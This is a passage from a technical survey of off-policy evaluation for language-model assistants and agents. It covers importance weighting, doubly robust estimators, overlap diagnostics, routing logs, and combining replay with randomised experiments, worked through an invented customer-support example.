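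The formula above only approximates the effective sample size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) defines the true quantity as the number of draws from the candidate itself that would give an estimate with the same variance. It then derives n / (1 + Var(w)) from that definition, and the formula estimates this expression from the sample. The derivation ignores the bias of SNIPS and drops a remainder term that nobody has shown to be small. For the support assistant, the approximation works well for SNIPS, whose true effective sample size is 302. Plain IPS is noisier, and its estimate from 1,000 logged tickets is only as precise as one from 150 draws from the candidate.

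The main weakness of the effective sample size is that its formula uses only the weights and ignores the outcome. Suppose the company wants to estimate B's complaint rate, and customers complain about 10% of short replies and never about long ones. A writes four times as many short replies as B, so its log has more of the replies that can draw complaints, and SNIPS on 1,000 of A's tickets is as precise as about 3,200 of B's. The formula still gives 308. Its result can never exceed the number of logged tickets and, as Elvira and colleagues point out, can never fall below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite. A low figure is a good reason to suspect that an estimate is imprecise, but a high figure does not establish that it is precise.

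### The direct method and the doubly robust estimator

The direct method dispenses with weights. The company uses the log to learn a function m̂(x, t) that predicts the outcome from the ticket and the reply, then averages its predictions over the candidate's replies:

V̂(DM) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ π(t | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, t)

The company can't sum over every possible reply, so it has B generate new replies to the logged tickets and averages the predictions for those replies. This method doesn't require knowing the probability of any reply.

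The estimate's bias is the average of m̂ − m over the candidate's replies, and m̂ is trained on A's log, which contains few of the long replies that B tends to produce. If m̂ ignores length and predicts A's overall rate of 68% for every reply, the estimate for B is also 68%. Xiang and colleagues classify ordinary judging as a direct method too, with the judge's score as m̂. It assumes that the score equals the expected outcome.

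Evaluating an agent that uses tools requires predicting more than the outcome of a reply, because the agent's next step depends on what the tools return. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore trains a simulator on logged runs and tests the new agent in it. This avoids importance weights, but errors in the simulator can distort the estimate.

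The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted log to correct it:

V̂(DR) = V̂(DM) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, tᵢ))

With the crude prediction of 68%, the company would expect 544 of the 800 short replies to resolve their tickets and 136 of the 200 long ones. The log shows 560 and 120. The correction is

(0.25 × 16 − 4 × 16) / 1,000 = −6 points

which brings the estimate from 68% to the correct 62%. If the predictions are right instead and the weights wrong, the differences average zero for each kind of reply and the weights have nothing to distort. The estimator is "doubly robust" because either ingredient is enough.

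Usually both are somewhat wrong. Dudík and colleagues give the exact bias for that case when m̂ comes from separate data. Let ρ be the true logging probability of a reply divided by the probability the company uses. The biases, averaged over the candidate's replies, are:

Direct method: E[m̂ − m]

IPS: E[(ρ − 1)m]

Doubly robust: E[(1 − ρ)(m̂ − m)]

The doubly robust bias multiplies two errors, so it is small when both are modest. Suppose the company believes that A writes 25% of its replies long, when the true share is 20%, and keeps the crude prediction:

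| Estimator | Estimate with correct probabilities | Estimate with the wrong share | Standard error, correct probabilities, 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 62.0% | 53.3% | 4.0 points |
| SNIPS | 62.0% | 62.5% | 2.8 points |
| Direct method, 68% for every reply | 68.0% | 68.0% | 1.5 points |
| Doubly robust, same prediction | 62.0% | 63.3% | 2.8 points |

The percentages are the values each estimator would approach with a very large log. The direct method has the smallest standard error, but it is the only estimator that converges to the wrong value when the probabilities are correct. SNIPS has little error with the wrong share because the mistake amounts to assuming that B writes long replies 75% of the time instead of 80%, and long and short replies have similar resolution rates. Its error would be larger if those rates differed more.

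Better predictions would barely reduce the doubly robust standard error here. They remove the noise from differences between replies, but a ticket with a 60% chance of being resolved is still recorded as 0 or 1, and the weight of 4 magnifies the gap between that outcome and the prediction.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. The right answer for every case was known, so they could calculate any policy's true value. They simulated a log by choosing an answer at random for each case and hiding whether the others would have been right. Over 500 repetitions on each dataset, IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, as expected when the logging probabilities are exact, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The direct method, with a simple linear predictor, had a much larger bias. The datasets had between 4 and 26 possible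 answers per case, far fewer than the replies a language model can write.

The prediction m̂ can also be a judge's score, corrected using a small set of human ratings or outcomes. This works only if the judge's errors on A's replies help predict its errors on B's.

### Where the probabilities come from

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product:

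π(t | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(t_k | x, t₁, …, t_(k−1))

To find the probability that B would have written one of A's replies, the company gives B the ticket followed by A's text and records the probability B assigns to each successive token in the reply. This method, teacher forcing, doesn't require B to generate any text. Suppose A gave the four tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and B gives them 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. The product is 0.18 for A and 0.1512 for B, so the weight is 0.1512/0.18 = 0.84. In a reply of several hundred tokens, small differences between the models' token probabilities multiply into very large or very small weights.

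The probabilities must describe the policy as deployed, so B must score the text under its own system prompt and at its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. A reply's probability is harder to compute for models that reason privately before replying, because the same reply can follow many different chains of reasoning and its probability is the sum over all of them.

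Many companies cannot get these numbers, which require an interface that returns B's probabilities for text that A wrote, not only for tokens that B has just generated. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for chat models, and that Fireworks AI was the only host of open-weight models where they found it reliable. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* documents the two options involved, which return log probabilities and echo the prompt. OpenAI's older completions interface also has an echo option, but the company said in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it had no plans to release new models on that interface. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which had replaced its earlier completion models.

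Even where the interface exists, the log probabilities it returns can be inaccurate. Landesberg and Narayan included a "clone" among their policies, which used the same model and prompt as the logging policy but a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%. They attribute this to variation between calls to the interface and rounding in the sums of log probabilities. If the errors were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the log of the weight, accumulated over a whole reply, would be enough to produce that figure.

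Xiang and colleagues represent each prompt and reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. They then weight the old model's labelled replies to resemble the new model's replies as closely as possible. This method doesn't use probabilities, so it works with any closed model, but it assumes instead that the errors the weights must correct are similar for texts close together in the space.

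A company can also evaluate a smaller choice than the full text of a response. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a randomised policy that picks which multimedia asset to show a small share of members and records the exact probability of each pick, so the company can apply IPS without estimating probabilities. The health-coaching study evaluates choices of tool and style, but it had to estimate the logging probabilities, and its estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for style and 16 for tools.

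The support company could do the same by having A choose at random between a short and a long template, and so learn the value of a different mix of A's templates. That value equals B's only if B's long replies work as well as A's. This is true in the invented example but would need checking in a real one.

### Reusing human rankings

As with A's tickets, a company might ask whether it can reuse people's judgments of one model's replies to evaluate another model. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formulation of this problem. In its setting, a model produces an ordered list of K replies to a prompt, chosen from L possible replies, and a person reorders the list by preference. The model's value is the probability that the person also puts the model's first reply first.

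Plain IPS weights each logged list by the probability that the candidate would produce the same replies in the same order. Bhargava and colleagues improve on it by assuming that a person's favourite depends on which replies are in the list and not on their order. The order then carries no information about preferences, and the weight can ignore it. Their estimator, SetIPS, is

V̂(SetIPS) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ν(Sᵢ | xᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ | xᵢ)] × π(tᵢ* | Sᵢ, xᵢ)

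Here Sᵢ is the set of replies in the list, and ν and ν₀ are the probabilities that the candidate and the logging policy, respectively, produce that set in any order. The last factor is the probability that the candidate would put the person's favourite, tᵢ*, first among those replies.

In an example with two possible replies, both are always in the list, and people prefer the second. The logging policy puts the first reply on top 80% of the time, and the candidate does so 20% of the time. The candidate's value, the share of lists with the preferred reply on top, is therefore 0.8. Plain IPS records 0 for 80% of the logged lists and 4 for the other 20%, which averages 0.8 but is very noisy. SetIPS records 0.8 every time, with a weight of 1, because the set of replies never changes. If the list always contained the same seven replies, there would be 5,040 possible orders but still only one full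 set.

Bhargava and colleagues also define a direct method, which learns a reward model from the rankings, and doubly robust versions of the two weighted estimators, IPS and SetIPS. They prove that the weighted estimators are unbiased if the probabilities are correct, and that the doubly robust versions are unbiased if either the probabilities or the reward model is correct.

They first tested all five on simulated problems with seven possible replies, usually with 3,000 logged lists of two. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust version of SetIPS had the smallest error across the list lengths they tried. Plain IPS was worst when the list contained all seven replies. When they added noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became the least accurate, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy. On the easier task of ranking five policies, the doubly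 robust version of SetIPS was always among the best. The direct method was also among the best when its reward model had the right form.

The test with real text used 500 prompts from the public dataset Nectar, each with seven replies from popular models. The logging policy was Phi3, a small model from Microsoft, and the candidates were mixtures of Phi3 and Meta's Llama3. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two replies, and plain IPS was the least accurate at every length. The direct method did well with lists of two because the two best replies to most prompts were about equally good, so a constant guess of 50% was nearly right and the weights only added noise.

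In this experiment, Phi3 and Llama3 only assigned probabilities to seven existing replies, and the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to one. The test therefore does not show that the weights would work on replies the models write themselves. The value is also narrower than a deployer needs because, as Xiang and colleagues observe, it concerns the ranking of replies more than the quality of what a model generates. A model that always offers two equally good or equally bad replies scores 50%.

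## Checking whether the logs cover the new model's behaviour

Overlap is the extent to which the logging policy produces the responses the candidate would produce, and importance weighting is precise only if there is enough of it. The support example has a fair amount, since 1,000 of A's tickets give about as much information as 308 of B's. But that calculation treated all long replies as identical, which was safe only because nothing except length affected the outcome. A company that computes weights from the probability of the full text will usually find much less overlap.

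### How length reduces overlap

The weight of a reply is the product of its tokens' weights, r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k, where each r is the candidate's probability for that token divided by the logging policy's. If the tokens are independent, the expected squares multiply too:

E[w²] = E[r₁²] × E[r₂²] × … × E[r_k²]

The effective sample size of n logged replies is then about n / E[w²]. Suppose E[r²] is 1.05 for every token, so the two policies are quite similar. This would happen if, at every step, A chose evenly between two words and B picked one of them 61% of the time.

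| Length of reply | Expected squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 logged replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.65 | 3,770 |
| 100 tokens | 131 | 76 |
| 200 tokens | about 17,000 | 0.6 |

At 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, the whole log is less informative about B than one reply from B would be. Real tokens depend on one another, so the decline won't be this regular.

A company that computed the effective sample size from such a log would get a misleadingly high number. In the two-word example it would typically be a few dozen, because the replies with the largest weights are so rare that the log contains none of them. The company could detect their absence from the average weight, which would be around 0.7 instead of 1.

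*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that, for bounded outcomes, a weighted estimate is sure to be accurate if n is much larger than the expected squared weight, E[w²]. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show that, in a fairly general setting, the required sample is smaller, about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over the candidate's replies. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of rare, enormous weights, but the required sample still grows exponentially with reply length. In the two-word example, D is 0.025 per token, so exp(D) is about 155 at 200 tokens and about 24,000 at 400.

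Real logs can cover a new model's behaviour just as poorly. When Landesberg and Narayan changed only the system prompt, the effective sample size fell to 0.6% of 4,961 replies, or about 30; with a larger model it was 0.7%. They also ran a simulation with exact probabilities to rule out errors in the weights. As replies grew from 25 to 400 tokens, the typical error of IPS rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5 for medium and large differences between policies. The simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so the weights of the other tokens added only noise.

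### Why smoothed weights can mislead

An analyst can raise the effective sample size by smoothing the weights. Landesberg and Narayan fit curves in which the weight only rises or only falls as the judge's score increases, combine them to minimise variance, and rescale the result to average 1. The combination can also include a constant weight of 1, which does not depend on the candidate. Smoothing raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% for their three policies other than the clone, but the smoothed estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time.

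For example, suppose the company replaces each reply's weight in the support log with the average weight of all replies that got the same verdict. Replies that passed then have a weight of 1.19, and replies that failed have a weight of 0.67.

| Weights | Effective size of 1,000 tickets | Estimated resolution rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.25 and 4) | 308 | 62.0% |
| Averaged by the judge's verdict | 941 | 67.8% |
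| All equal to 1 | 1,000 | 68.0% |

Averaging by verdict triples the effective sample size, but it also moves the estimate almost all the way back to A's resolution rate. The averaging would be harmless if the verdict reflected everything about a reply that affects resolution. Here it doesn't reflect the effect of length, the only feature that matters. The company should therefore compute the effective sample size before averaging, and check for bias if it rises a lot afterwards.

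### The coverage-limited precision bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of weighting with a lower limit on its standard error. They take a region T of prompts and replies that matters for the candidate, and prove that

standard error ≥ [σ_T × α / √(βn)] × √(1 + χ²)

For the support assistant, T can be the set of all long replies:

| Term | Meaning | Support example |
|---|---|---|
| σ_T | The smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any prompt and reply in T | √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 |
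| α | Share of the candidate's replies in T | 0.8 |
| β | Share of the logging policy's replies in T | 0.2 |
| n | Number of logged replies | 1,000 |
| χ² | Mismatch within T: the expected squared weight there, after rescaling each policy's probabilities to add up to 1 in T, minus 1 | 0 |

The minimum standard error is 0.49 × 0.8 / √200, or 2.8 percentage points. SNIPS has a standard error slightly above this, and plain IPS has one of 4.0 points. If only 1% of A's replies were long, the minimum would be 12.4 points, too large to detect a six-point difference between models.

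The proof includes only the noise in the outcome for a fixed prompt and reply, and only inside T, so the real error can be much larger than the bound. If the label is a judge's score that never varies for the same text, σ_T is zero and the bound is uninformative.

The floor applies to the true weights. Smoothed weights can bring the standard error below it, but this introduces bias. Landesberg and Narayan therefore overstate the bound when they say that smoothing cannot overcome it. In the support example, averaging by verdict cuts the standard error of IPS to 1.6 points, which is below the floor, but leaves the estimate 5.8 points too high.

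The paper measures β with target-typicality coverage (TTC), the share of logged replies that fall in a region T. A reply's surprisal is its negative log probability under the candidate, divided by its number of tokens. T contains every reply whose surprisal is at or below the 90th percentile for the candidate's own replies, which fixes α at 0.9. TTC was 49% for the changed system prompt and 19% for the larger model.

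Their rule is not to rely on logs alone if TTC is below 0.7. They chose this threshold for their own conditions (about 5,000 prompts and a smallest difference of interest of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) and did not derive it from the bound. At 0.7, the coverage penalty α/√β is only 0.9/√0.7 = 1.08, which increases the standard error by 8%.

TTC predicts the rest of the bound poorly. The changed system prompt had much better coverage than the larger model, but Landesberg and Narayan put the total inflation of its standard error at 60 times, compared with 24 times for the larger model. Most of the inflation must come from mismatch within T.

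A log can pass the check even when most of the candidate's behaviour is missing from it. Model B writes a short reply 20% of the time and a long one the other 80%. The 20% probability adds 1.6 to a short reply's total surprisal, or 0.03 per token over 50 tokens. If B assigns high probability to the words of A's short replies, a log with no long replies could have a TTC close to 1.

### The checks in order

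A company should start with the probabilities, because errors there invalidate every later check.

| Check | Expected result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the same text several times | Identical log probabilities, with token values that add up to the reply's total | Totals change between calls, or some replies have no probability |
| 2. Treat a clone of the logging policy as the candidate | Every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100% | Weights vary although the policy is the same |
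| 3. Average the raw weights | About 1 | An average well below 1, because the log lacks replies the candidate would write |
| 4. Compare the weighted log with a sample of the candidate's replies | The same share of long replies, refusals and other visible features | Long replies make up 50% of the weighted log but 80% of the sample |
| 5. Compute the effective sample size and the largest weight before smoothing | At least 30% of the log, with no dominant reply | A handful of replies determine the estimate |
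| 6. Compute TTC | At least 0.7 | Few logged replies look ordinary for the candidate |
| 7. Repeat checks 3 to 5 for important groups | Similar results in each | Good overlap on easy tickets, almost none on hard ones |

The 30% in the fifth check is Landesberg and Narayan's default, and it limits the variance to at most 3.3 times what equal weights would give. They also compare the distributions of the judge's scores under the two policies, using the affinity Σ√(pq), where p and q are the shares of each policy's replies with a given score. Their threshold is 0.85. The two support models have an affinity of 0.99 because the judge passes similar shares of their replies, 64% for A and 76% for B. This comparison would therefore miss the large difference in length.

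Their own clone failed the second check, with a TTC of 80% instead of the expected 90%. Research on reinforcement learning suggests how such errors arise. Developers often use one program to generate text and another to compute the training updates, with the same model in both. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the resulting differences in token probabilities to low-level code, the order of arithmetic operations and numerical precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference is small but that for a few extreme tokens it can reach 1.0, the largest difference possible. A company that records A's probabilities in one system and scores B's in another runs the same risk. Passing the clone test shows that the probabilities are consistent,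 but it doesn't show that the log covers a different model.

Even a sound effective sample size predicts accuracy only roughly. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared such diagnostics with the actual error of IPS in 540 controlled settings. The rank correlation between effective sample size and error was −0.41, so larger values tended to go with smaller errors. But when the study ranked 12 candidates on the same log, the median correlation was only −0.11, and the correlation was negative in 58% of logs. Effective sample size is therefore little help in picking the most trustworthy of several estimates from one log.

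### Short outputs and close policies

Logs are more useful when the output is short, such as a category label or a yes-or-no decision, or when the policies are very close. If the expected squared weight is 1.001 per token instead of 1.05, then 10,000 logged replies of 200 tokens are equivalent to about 8,200 replies from the new model. Engineers can't rely on intuition to judge closeness, because changing one system prompt was enough to ruin the overlap in Landesberg and Narayan's test. Close policies also tend to have similar values, so a company needs a more precise estimate to tell them apart.

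In best-of-N sampling, the loss of overlap doesn't depend on length. The model writes N replies and a scoring function picks the best, so a reply's weight depends only on its rank. With no ties, the expected squared weight is N²/(2N − 1). At N = 4 it is 2.3, and a log keeps 44% of its effective size. That share falls as N grows. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), 3,973 maths prompts gave an effective sample size of about 25 at N = 256.

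### Small menus and routers

A company can avoid the length problem by evaluating a choice made before the text is written. Suppose a policy picks an action a from a menu of tools, styles or models, and the chosen option then writes the reply t. If the options themselves stay the same, the probability of the text cancels:

w = [π(a | x) × p(t | x, a)] / [π₀(a | x) × p(t | x, a)] = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

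For example, a router might send 90% of tickets to a small model and 10% to a large one, at random. The company wants to evaluate a rule that sends the hard half of tickets to the large model and the easy half to the small one. Easy tickets that went to the small model get a weight of 1.11, hard tickets that went to the large model get 10, and the rest get 0. A log of 1,000 tickets then has an effective sample size of about 180, regardless of how long the replies are.

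Giving every option a minimum probability limits the weights. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a router that chooses at random among K options with probability ε and follows its usual policy otherwise. With four models and ε = 0.2, each model has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so no weight can exceed 20. However, the random choices give some customers a model that the router rates lower. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* studies how to choose the probabilities in advance, including when the firm does not yet know which policies it will want to evaluate.

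*OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a production router that picks one model per request from a fixed pool and observes a reward combining quality, cost and operational penalties. The operator can change the pool between periods. Old logs can then be used to test a new routing rule for the old models, but they contain no data on a model that has just been added. The support company has the same problem if B has never served a ticket.

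Many routing logs don't record the probability of each choice of model. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) estimates this probability from the query and uses it in a doubly robust estimator. Ignoring how queries had been assigned to models made the resulting router substantially worse. The correction can account for an influence on the choice only if the log records that influence.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains on RouterBench, a public benchmark with every model's score on every prompt, but hides all the scores except the chosen model's. Researchers can use a full set of scores like this to check an off-policy estimate against the true value.

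When the options are prompts, different prompts can produce nearly the same text. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) therefore applies importance weights to the sentences, averaging over the prompts that could have produced them. A click on a sentence counts as evidence about every prompt likely to produce it, not only the logged prompt.

### The health-coaching pilot

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* applied menu-based evaluation to a deployed assistant. Seven students uploaded their health data and talked to the coach over several days, producing 350 turns in 23 sessions. They rated 280 of the turns from one to five stars. At each turn the coach could use a web search, a code executor, an email tool or no tool, and could reply concisely or in detail, which makes eight combinations.

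The researchers compared four ways of choosing tools. They weighted each turn by the ratio for the tool multiplied by the ratio for the style. They used SNIPS to estimate a score based on tool success and engagement, and a doubly robust estimator for satisfaction, with a further correction for turns that users did not rate. A combined score gave satisfaction more weight for users with low health literacy and tool success more weight for the others.

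| Policy | Tool and engagement score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, but it did worse than never using one on both of the separate measures. This can happen because the columns use different scales and estimators, so the combined score is not the sum of the other two. Which policy ranks first therefore depends on how the researchers combined the measures. The intervals also overlap, and they come from resampling sessions, which treats several sessions with the same student as independent.

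The average hid large differences between users. For those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered the tool and engagement score by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436, compared with never using one. For those with high literacy and low confidence, both measures rose by more than 0.5. There were only seven people across the four groups, so these may be differences between individuals rather than between groups. They are still a good reason to check the results for each group before adopting the policy with the best average.

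The researchers replaced any weight above 50 with 50. This clipping limits the influence of a single turn but adds bias. It affected at most 0.29% of the weights, or about one turn in 350. The pilot does not report the effective sample size, which can be small even when few weights are clipped. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) capped each step's weight at 20 when evaluating sepsis treatments on 500 patient trajectories. For a policy that chose treatments at random, the cap affected 0.84% of steps, yet a single trajectory had 99% of the total weight. The coaching pilot probably has better overlap because it doesn't multiply weights across turns, but one turn with a weight of 50 could still account for about a seventh of the total weight.

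Not multiplying across turns is also why the pilot claims no long-run value. Let z be the conversation so far and m(z, a) the average reward for taking action a at that point. The pilot estimates

E[ Σₐ π(a | z) m(z, a) ], with z drawn from the logging policy's conversations

Estimating the new policy's long-run value would require conversations that the policy itself had shaped. Users of a coach that always used tools might lose interest by the tenth turn, or learn to ask better questions. The log does not contain these conversations in the proportions the new policy would produce, and weighting the current choice does not correct for the history that led to it.

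### Agents that take many steps

Correcting for the history as well requires multiplying the weights of all the steps. If the expected squared weight is 1.2 per step, the expected squared product is about 2.5 after five steps and 9,100 after fifty, so having a small menu of options no longer keeps the estimate reliable. In the sepsis evaluation, the 500 trajectories had an effective sample size of 2.1 for the basic language-model policy.

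Instead of weighting logged runs, some evaluators splice them together. They assume that if model B took over from model A halfway through a task, the rest would go as it did in B's own logged run. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this assumption with about 900 runs on software-repair tasks. She stopped agents 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment and continued with either the same model or another. After an early switch to another model, the next action changed in about three-quarters of cases. When the same model continued, it changed in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other. Only 3% to 8% of the later states in the original log still applied after the switch.

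The spliced logs also gave wrong predictions in all five cases where success was either predicted or achieved. They missed three successes and predicted two that did not happen. The study does not show how often splicing would misrank capable agents, because it had only five such cases and the small models it tested solved almost nothing. Gonuguntla accepts that logged answers are sound for routing single questions, because the question does not depend on which model answers it.

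*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) handles the problem with two evaluations. The offline evaluation uses fixed decision points where the result of each available action is already stored, and averages the results of the actions the controller selects. This average doesn't capture how repeated interventions change the rest of a task, so the second evaluation runs the complete agent in a test environment.

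Fitted Q-evaluation offers another way to use multi-step logs without multiplying weights. It learns a function Q(z, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state z and following the candidate afterwards, by repeatedly fitting

Q(z, a) ≈ r + Σₐ′ π(a′ | z′) Q(z′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, z′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. If the log lacks the candidate's usual actions, Q has to extrapolate, and the estimate may be precise but wrong. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the method to simplified states and actions and uses the results only to rank candidate policies, then tests the top few online.

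## Replaying prompts and randomising model choice

A company can usually compare two language models by running both on the same stored prompt, a method called replay. A patient, by contrast, can't take a second drug under the same conditions as the first. Replay generates the candidate model's replies directly, so it doesn't need importance weights or a log that contains similar replies.

The support company would run models A and B on the same stored tickets. A routing rule that once sent A the hard tickets no longer matters, because both models answer all of them. Each model must receive everything it would have had in deployment, including its system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that a company can often store these inputs. Without them, a replayed model might look up the customer's account as it stands today, after staff have fixed the problem.

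Replay cannot supply the customer's reaction. If A's reply resolved a ticket last month, the log contains that outcome, but the customer never saw the reply that B writes today. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) expresses the problem formally. For a prompt x, an old reply t and a new reply t′, in general

P(Y | x, t) ≠ P(Y | x, t′)

so the logged outcome is not a valid label for the new reply. The paper trains a model to predict user reactions and checks it against held-out logged ones, but accepts that it is not a perfect guide to reactions nobody has observed.

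Benchmarks built on replay need a substitute for users' reactions to the new replies. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) reruns models on stored user turns and estimates satisfaction with a calibrated evaluator. By that estimate, the top models improved on the original reply in roughly 42% to 46% of cases, but no user read the new replies. Li and colleagues also have no user data on a candidate before launch. They run it on a fixed suite and check whether the measurements agree with later randomised experiments.

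### When customers choose the model

A company that already offers both models has customer reactions to each, but different kinds of customer may be using each model. Suppose customers can choose between A and B, and half of them are patient and follow instructions to the end, so any reply is ten percentage points more likely than average to resolve their ticket. The other half are hurried, and any reply is ten points less likely than average to do so. Four in five patient customers pick B, which is known for thorough answers, and four in five hurried customers pick A.

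| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its customers who are patient | 20% | 80% |
| Resolution rate in the log | 62% | 68% |
| True value | 68% | 62% |

The log exactly swaps the two values. If the company doesn't record patience, it can't correct this by comparing similar customers.

Evaluating the text instead of the model is not enough either. Long replies go mostly to patient customers, so in the log they resolve 63.6% of tickets, against a true rate of 60%. Short replies resolve 66.4%, against a true rate of 70%. If the company applied the logged rates to the mix of replies each model writes in replay, it would estimate 65.8% for A and 64.2% for B, a gap of 1.7 points instead of the true 6.

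Assigning the models at random gives patient and hurried customers short and long replies in the same proportions. The resolution rates are then 70% and 60%, and the replayed mixes give the correct values of 68% and 62%.

### What the theorem requires

Jin and Syrgkanis prove a general version of this result. Their causal graph has five variables: the recorded context, the user's hidden state, the choice of model, the reply and the outcome. The hidden state influences both the choice of model and the outcome, but it does not affect the reply once the model and context are fixed. The model affects the outcome only through the reply.

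The method combines a simulator, which does the replay, with a small randomised experiment and a large log in which users chose their own models. The experiment is small because overriding users' choices is costly and disruptive. Besides the graph, the theorem needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Chance alone decides which model a customer gets in the experiment | Staff move angry customers to the other model |
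| Valid simulator | Replay yields the replies the model would write in deployment, and all of them could also occur in the experiment | The supplier has updated the model since the experiment |
| Consistent outcomes | The same reply to the same customer has the same chance of success in the log, the experiment and deployment | The log counts repeat contacts for two days and the experiment for seven |
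| No hidden influence on the reply | Given the model and the recorded context, the user's state does not affect the text | The model reads a customer profile that the company did not store |
| Same population | The experiment has the same mix of contexts as the target population | The experiment runs only at weekends |

Let m(x, t) again be the average outcome when ticket x receives reply t. The theorem is that

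V(π) = E[ average of m(x, t) over the replies t that π writes in replay ]

with m(x, t) = E[Y | x, t] in the experiment. This is the formula behind importance weighting, but the replies now come from the simulator and their values from the experiment.

The proof uses the assumptions in turn. Randomisation makes the user's state independent of the model, and the state can't affect the reply in any other way. Customers who receive a particular reply to a given ticket in the experiment are therefore no more patient, on average, than those who receive another, so their average outcome is an unbiased estimate of that reply's value. Consistency means that the reply has the same value in deployment. A valid simulator produces the mix of replies that users would see in deployment, and the final assumption ensures that the mix of tickets also matches.

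The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. The company could compare those models' average outcomes directly, but replay gives a more precise estimate. In an experiment with 100 tickets per model, the simple difference between A and B has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. About 100 of the 200 replies are short and 100 are long, so the company can estimate the resolution rate for each length using replies from both models. Applying those rates to each model's mix of short and long replies in the replay cuts the standard error to 4.0 points, as if the experiment had been 2.8 times as large. This gain depends on knowing that only length matters. With real text, the company has to learn which features matter, and a poor prediction of m would bias the result.

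Jin and Syrgkanis go further and state that identification is impossible without randomisation, however large the log. Their graph does not support this, because it satisfies the conditions for front-door adjustment, Judea Pearl's method of using the step between a cause and its effect to remove hidden confounding. In the support log, long replies resolve 54% of tickets among customers who chose A and 66% among those who chose B. Half of all customers chose each model, so the adjusted rate for long replies is the average, 60%, which is correct. The method works here because both groups received both kinds of reply. When every reply is a different long text, there is almost never a matching reply in the other group, so in practice the experiment is still needed.

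### Six ways to use the log

An experiment with 20 or 100 labelled outcomes is a small base for predicting the value of any possible reply. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore compare six families of estimator, which differ in how they use the log:

| Family | How it predicts the outcome of a reply |
|---|---|
| Experiment only | Learns from the randomised outcomes and ignores the log |
| Log only | Learns from the logged outcomes and accepts their bias |
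| Representation | Uses extra labels in the log to learn a compact description of replies, then learns from the experiment how that description relates to the outcome |
| Grounded | Starts from the log-only prediction and uses the experiment to estimate and subtract its bias |
| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Fits one prediction to both datasets |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from the log-only prediction and fits the remaining error to both datasets |

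CVCI chooses its prediction to minimise

(1 − λ) × average squared error in the experiment + λ × average squared error in the log

plus a penalty on large coefficients. It sets λ by testing how well each setting predicts experimental outcomes for models left out of the fit. The log therefore gets more weight when it helps to predict unconfounded outcomes.

Each estimator recommends a model for each context. The tests measure regret, which is the average amount by which the recommended model's value falls short of the best model's.

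The first test used real news articles and generated summaries, but the outcomes were computed from a known formula, so the true values were available. Its 24 settings combined six strengths of self-selection, logs of 2,000 or 20,000 records, and experiments with 20 or 100. CVCI had the lowest regret in 12 settings, the experiment-only method in five, the log-only method in four, Grounded in two and CVCI-Residual in one. When the log was large and the experiment small, CVCI had the lowest regret at every strength of self-selection. When both were large, the experiment-only method had the lowest regret at five of the six strengths.

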